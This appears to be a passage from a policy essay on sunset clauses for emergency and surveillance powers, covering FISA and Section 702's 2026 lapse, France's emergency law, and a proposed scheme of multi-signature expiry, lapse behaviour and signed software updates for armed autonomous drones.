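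Congress kept renewing these three FISA provisions. Liu (2021), in *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions*, lists extensions to the end of 2009, February 2010, February 2011, May 2011 and June 2015. In September 2009 the Justice Department told a senator that investigators had not yet relied on the lone wolf power, and Congress renewed it six more times after that.

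The June 2015 deadline was different because the public now knew that the National Security Agency was using section 215 to collect Americans' telephone records in bulk. Edward Snowden, a former contractor, had revealed this in 2013. The controversy delayed renewal, and all three powers expired on June 1, 2015. The next day Congress restored them in a law that placed new limits on surveillance.

The powers expired again on March 15, 2020, and Congress has not brought them back. Both chambers passed different renewal bills that spring, but the effort failed after President Trump threatened a veto. A clause still lets the government use the powers in investigations that began before the expiry date, or that concern possible offences committed before it.

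Of 17 temporary powers, 14 became permanent within five years and three ended in 2020. This record only modestly supports Gersen. The main reform came when a deadline followed a leak, and the renewals of the unused lone wolf power suggest that a deadline alone prompted little scrutiny.

### Section 702 and the lapse of June 2026

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress passed in 2008, lets intelligence agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American communications companies without a court order for each target. The agencies also collect Americans' messages with those foreigners, and the FBI can search them without a warrant. The government says more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on information collected under Section 702.

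Congress renewed Section 702 for five years in 2012, six in 2018 and two in 2024. The 2024 vote came just after the midnight deadline, so the section briefly lapsed (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In April 2026 the House rejected renewals of five years and 18 months, and Congress agreed only to an extension until April 30 (Michigan Public). Congress then passed a 45-day extension, by 261–111 in the House (Michigan Public). On June 11 the House failed to pass another short extension (Roll Call, *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse*, 2026), and the section expired the next day.

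The threat from abroad had hardly changed since April. According to Michigan Public's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026), legislators had been moving toward a three-year deal when Trump picked Bill Pulte, a housing official known for using his housing post to attack the president's perceived enemies, as acting director of national intelligence. Democrats who usually support the intelligence agencies refused to renew the section while Pulte was Trump's choice. The vote was therefore a judgment about who would hold the power. That is a legitimate reason to withhold a power that its holder could abuse, but it also means that a useful power can lapse for reasons unrelated to the threat.

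The surveillance continued after the section lapsed. Under the law's transition rules, an order issued before the expiry stays in effect until its own end date, and a special court had approved a year of collection in March. The agencies can therefore continue until March 17, 2027 (Sledge, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, 2026), 278 days after the section expired. Companies that refuse to comply risk fines of $250,000 a day. It was unclear in June whether agencies could add new targets under the March approval (Defense One, 2026). If Congress does nothing by March, the government will generally need an individual court order for each target, with evidence that the target is a foreign power or its agent (Congressional Research Service, *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal*, 2026).

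This delay gives Congress time to settle its differences without a sudden loss of intelligence, but it also weakens the deadline. Section 702 was still expired on December 4, when *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reported that the government wanted Congress to restore it. Supporters have considered restoring it through the annual defence bill, which would let the outgoing Congress decide before a new Democratic majority, which would probably reform the law, takes over (Baratta, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, 2026).

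### France moves emergency powers into ordinary law

France's state of emergency ended on schedule, but its main powers remained in force. The government declared it on the night of the Paris attacks in November 2015. Under a 1955 law, only parliament could extend it beyond 12 days, and the National Assembly first voted to do so by 551 to 6. Police could search homes without a judge's approval, and the interior minister could place people under house arrest. Within weeks, the authorities had put 24 climate activists under house arrest ahead of a United Nations summit in Paris.

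On July 14, 2016, President François Hollande said he would let the emergency end later that month. That evening a man drove a truck into a crowd in Nice, killing 86 people, and parliament extended the emergency for six months. It extended the emergency six times in all.

The government of Hollande's successor, Emmanuel Macron, ended the emergency on November 1, 2017, the day a new counterterrorism law took effect. The law gave the authorities modified versions of the emergency powers to set up security zones around events, close places of worship, search homes, and restrict a suspect's movements. Parliament required a judge to approve each search, and the minister could no longer confine suspects to their homes, only to an area at least as large as their municipality. These four powers were to expire at the end of 2020, but parliament extended them into 2021 and then made them permanent.

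Defenders can fairly say that a narrower law that involves a judge is better than an emergency that parliament keeps renewing. The law's powers apply only to preventing terrorism, a limit that would have protected the climate activists. But the end of the emergency did not restore the law as it stood in 2015. Ackerman's rule would not have prevented this, because it requires rising majorities only to extend an emergency, and a legislature can pass an ordinary law with a simple majority.

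### Emergencies and democratic decline across countries

Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney, in *Autocratization by Decree* (2021), studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that a democracy was 75 percent more likely to erode under a state of emergency than without one. This increase is relative, so if 4 in 100 democracies eroded in a year without an emergency, for example, the finding would imply 7 in 100 in a year with one.

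The comparison can't show that emergencies cause the decline. Governments declare them during riots, insurgencies and economic crises, which damage democracies anyway. A leader who already intends to seize power may declare one as a first step, in which case the intention explains both the emergency and the decline. An emergency that suspends press freedom or freedom of assembly can also lower a country's democracy score by itself, because the scores usually count these freedoms. Researchers can control for recorded events such as wars and protests, but not for a leader's intentions, which they can't observe.

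About nine in ten constitutions contain emergency clauses. The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt compared these clauses and found that, after adjusting for the severity of natural disasters, more people died in countries whose clauses gave the executive greater advantages. They had not expected this and thought the most plausible explanation was that governments used disasters as a pretext to gain power. That explanation is an inference, and countries that give their executives sweeping powers may also have worse hospitals or building standards, which could account for the deaths.

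Huq and Ginsburg (2019) distinguish rapid democratic collapse, through a coup or emergency powers, from the gradual erosion of elections, free speech and the rule of law by ordinary legal means. A country with excellent rules on emergencies could still decline in the second way.

### A model of how long a stale order lasts

A simple model gives the average time a stale order stays in force under an expiry rule. Suppose the order is reviewed every *T* days, and each review has the same chance *q* of ending it if it is stale, whatever earlier reviews decided. The order becomes stale at a random moment between two reviews, so the next review is *T*/2 days away on average. Ending the order takes 1/*q* reviews on average, and each one after the first adds *T* days. The average time is therefore *T*/2 + *T*(1/*q* − 1) days, which simplifies to *T*(1/*q* − 1/2).

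| Days between reviews | *q* = 1 | *q* = 0.5 | *q* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 365 | 183 days | 548 days | 3,468 days |
| 90 | 45 days | 135 days | 855 days |
| 30 | 15 days | 45 days | 285 days |

If reviews every 90 days always catch a stale order, it lasts an average of 45 days after its reason ends. If each review has only a one-in-ten chance of catching it, the average rises to 855 days, or 285 days with reviews every 30 days. Keeping the 90-day interval but raising that chance, *q*, to 0.5 reduces the average to 135 days. If *q* stayed at 0.1, the legislature would have to vote about every 14 days to get the same result.

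The model leaves out several things, and most of these omissions make frequent reviews look better than they are. For example, it assumes that votes stay just as careful when held more often. If moving from 90-day to 30-day reviews cut *q* from 1 in 10 to 1 in 30, average stale time would rise slightly, from 855 to 885 days.

It also treats reviews as independent, although the same people usually conduct them and tend to decide the same way. If *q* is 0.9 in half of all countries and 0.1 in the other half, the average *q* is 0.5, but with 90-day reviews the average stale time is about 455 days, compared with 135 if every country had a *q* of 0.5. For captured renewers, who never refuse, *q* is zero and the order never ends. El Salvador's record fits captured renewers better than weak ones. If the emergency had been stale since spring 2022, renewers with a *q* of 0.1 would have had about a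 1 in 400 chance of extending it 57 times in a row.

The formula counts only the harm of keeping an order too long, but reviews can also end an order that a country still needs. If each review had a 2 percent chance of wrongly ending the order, an order needed for 720 days would have about a 15 percent chance of ending early with 90-day reviews and 38 percent with 30-day reviews. The formula also leaves out stretching, which can happen while the order is still justified, and orders that run on after a lapse, as the Section 702 approval has. Finally, it describes an average day, but a plotter who needs an armed force around a legislature for one night can wait for a night when an old order is available.

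### Who holds the renewal key

For an autonomous force, renewal could be a digital signature that the machines check before they act. Nobody has run such a force on these terms, so its design has to be based on the record of human forces. In the invented country whose drones guard nine government sites, the defence minister could amend the order alone. The legislature could instead have made the order expire every 90 days unless the minister, the speaker and a senior judge all signed its renewal.

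Requiring several signatures makes it harder for one person to keep a stale order in force, but it also makes accidental lapses more likely. If a minister, a speaker and a judge were each independently unreachable 5 percent of the time, a renewal that needed all three would fail about 14 percent of the time. Requiring any two would cut that to less than 1 percent, but it would let the minister and a friendly speaker bypass the judge. It would be better to require all three and let them sign at any time in the last two weeks of the term, since few officials are unreachable for that long. A fixed window would also prevent very early renewals, like the Reichstag's 1939 extension of Hitler's Enabling Act.

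The signers also need to be independent of one another. In El Salvador, one party controlled the presidency and the legislature and replaced the top judges in a single session, so it would have controlled all three signatures. Following Ackerman's idea, one key could go to the opposition, which could refuse to sign even if the government controlled every other office. The opposition might use its key to extract concessions, as each party does with budget deadlines. A country could accept that risk for drones guarding a ministry, because human guards can replace them, but accepting it for air defence would be reckless.

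Keys should belong to an office, which means someone has to transfer them when the office changes hands. A purge could therefore put them in the hands of loyalists. Myanmar's generals, for example, replaced the constitutional judges a week after their coup. To guard against this, the machines could require the departing official's signature for a transfer, or they could let a new keyholder withdraw an order but not renew one during the first few months. The second rule would cause some needless lapses after a death or resignation, but it would stop a new official from prolonging an order straight after a purge.

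### What the signers must certify

Section 702 offers a partial model. At least once a year, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence jointly sign a certification and submit it to the special court, as Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April* explains. But the court mainly checks the procedures for choosing targets and handling data, and does not consider whether the danger that led Congress to pass the law still exists.

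Any renewal of the drones' order should state when the last armed attack happened, which suspects remain at large, how often the drones challenged or fired on anyone, and why police could not do the job. The minister could sign this statement under oath, and an opposition-led committee could check it against the drones' logs. Judge Breyer was able to compare the orders extending the California Guard's service with conditions in Los Angeles, but presidents' emergency notices contain nothing that could be checked this way.

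The legislature could also decide in advance what would count as the end of the emergency. For example, after 180 days without an armed attack, the order could continue only if the minister showed a specific remaining danger. This deals with the argument that the drones must be working because things are calm. El Salvador's government and the Trump administration both made a similar argument about their own deployments. Since the drones might be preventing attacks, the legislature could first withdraw them from three of the nine sites and see whether anything changed.

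### When a new place needs a new grant

The minister in the invented country widened the drones' order by amendment. The minister could not have done this alone if every new place, target or purpose had required a new vote of the legislature. The software would enforce that rule by rejecting any action outside the original grant.

Real gunmen might attack a tenth site on a Sunday night. To allow for this, the order could let the minister send drones to a new site for 72 hours, for use against people who are shooting. The drones would then leave unless the legislature approved a longer stay. This power should not cover parliaments, courts or electoral commissions, because 72 hours is long enough to stop a vote. Those institutions could instead request protection themselves and dismiss the drones at any time, so the decision would rest with the people a plotter would want to trap.

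Ackerman's first step has the same weakness. He would let the executive act alone for one or two weeks because legislators need time to convene. That is reasonable for a response to terrorism, but Chun Doo-hwan's group took control of South Korea's army in one night. A rule for armed machines therefore has to restrict what they may do around the legislature from the first hour.

### What the machines do after a lapse

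When the drones' permission runs out, they could return to base, keep watching without firing, or disarm. Each choice protects against something different.

If the drones return to base, they can no longer surround a building, and anyone who later sees them around one knows something is wrong. But the sites lose their guard at a predictable hour, and a usurper could time an assault for then. The drones are also still armed and fuelled, so whoever controls the base could send them out again after getting past the signature check.

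Drones that may only observe after an authorization lapses still give some protection, since they can warn police about gunmen. This rule suits a border post or an air base, where a lapse is more likely to come from jamming or a missed signature than from a plot. It is much less suitable around a legislature, because deputies walking to a vote under armed drones cannot tell whether the machines may fire, and the recordings would show the government who met whom.

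Disarming gives the best protection against misuse. Crews would remove the ammunition and store it under a different authority, such as the national police, so that rearming the force would take people and time. This makes disarming the worst choice during an invasion, and aircraft can't be disarmed in flight.

When the permission ends, the drones could stop using force except against someone who is shooting at people, and keep watching for a day while human guards take over. They could then fly to base, where crews would disarm them within the week. The legislature would have to write the one-day period into the original grant and fund the human guards in advance. If no guards are available, ministers will correctly tell deputies at every renewal that letting the order lapse would leave the building unprotected.

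### Could a lapse leave a country undefended?

This objection is strongest for machines that face a foreign enemy. A missile defence system that stopped because legislators were quarrelling over a budget would invite attack. Also, *q* counts only the reviews that end a stale order, so a legislature that tries to raise it may also end orders it needs. The solution is to give different tasks different terms. Permission to shoot down incoming missiles could be lasting but narrow enough to be of little use in a coup, while any permission to use armed machines against people inside the country would expire quickly. A wartime legislature could also choose longer terms and set the expiry dates of different units weeks apart, so that one failed vote would not disarm them all.

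American experience suggests that governments can cope with some lapses. Congress has left the roving wiretap, section 215 and lone wolf powers expired for more than six years. After Section 702 expired, Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, told Michigan Public that the lapse was clearly not "a horrific risk", although he thought it irresponsible to accept any risk that Congress could easily avoid. These cases are reassuring about surveillance, where old orders continued after the lapse, but less so about weapons that would stop as soon as their authorization expired.

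A transition period like Section 702's would soften the effect of expiry, but 278 days is far too long for armed drones. Once the legislature's permission ends, the drones' stored orders should last no longer than human guards need to arrive.

### Keeping votes from becoming routine

Legislators who vote on the same order every 90 days will soon stop reading it. Congress has largely ignored its duty to consider ending national emergencies every six months, and it kept renewing a lone wolf surveillance power that investigators had not used. Ackerman's rising vote thresholds help because a vote that the government might lose gets attention. A short list also helps. If drones guard nine sites, deputies can discuss each one, but fifty emergencies on one calendar would probably be renewed together.

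The Section 702 fight shows that frequent votes need not be a formality. Congress dealt with the section repeatedly between April and June 2026, and the debate intensified as the deadlines got closer. It helped that a group of Republicans had long wanted a warrant requirement and was willing to defeat its own leaders, so the government needed votes from the other party. A legislature could create similar conditions by requiring some opposition votes for any renewal and by giving opposition members the drones' logs.

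### A usurper who ignores or rewrites the rule

The Enabling Act's expiry date did not stop Hitler, and Myanmar's generals got around theirs by reinterpreting it. A legislature can make an expiry rule harder to change by requiring the same majority to change it as to renew the order, and by putting both rules in the constitution. A party with nearly every seat could still change them, as El Salvador's governing party could. France's example shows why the expiry rule has to cover any law that authorizes the use of armed machines against people at home, whether or not the government calls the situation an emergency.

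If a usurper ignores the rule, soldiers may still follow an expired order when their officers tell them to, but drones that check for valid signatures would stop. To keep them flying, the usurper would have to obtain all the keys or replace the software on each drone. That would take hours and require technicians, any of whom could refuse or warn the deputies.

This protection works only if the usurper doesn't already control the software. A defence ministry that writes its own updates could remove the expiry check months before an election, in a patch that nobody outside the ministry reads. The drones would therefore have to reject any update not signed by the same three offices that renew the order, and engineers working for the legislature would have to read the code before the speaker signed. The ministry would still physically hold the drones, and a determined group could replace their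 computers. If the police stored the ammunition and issued only what each patrol needed, that group would have very little of it.
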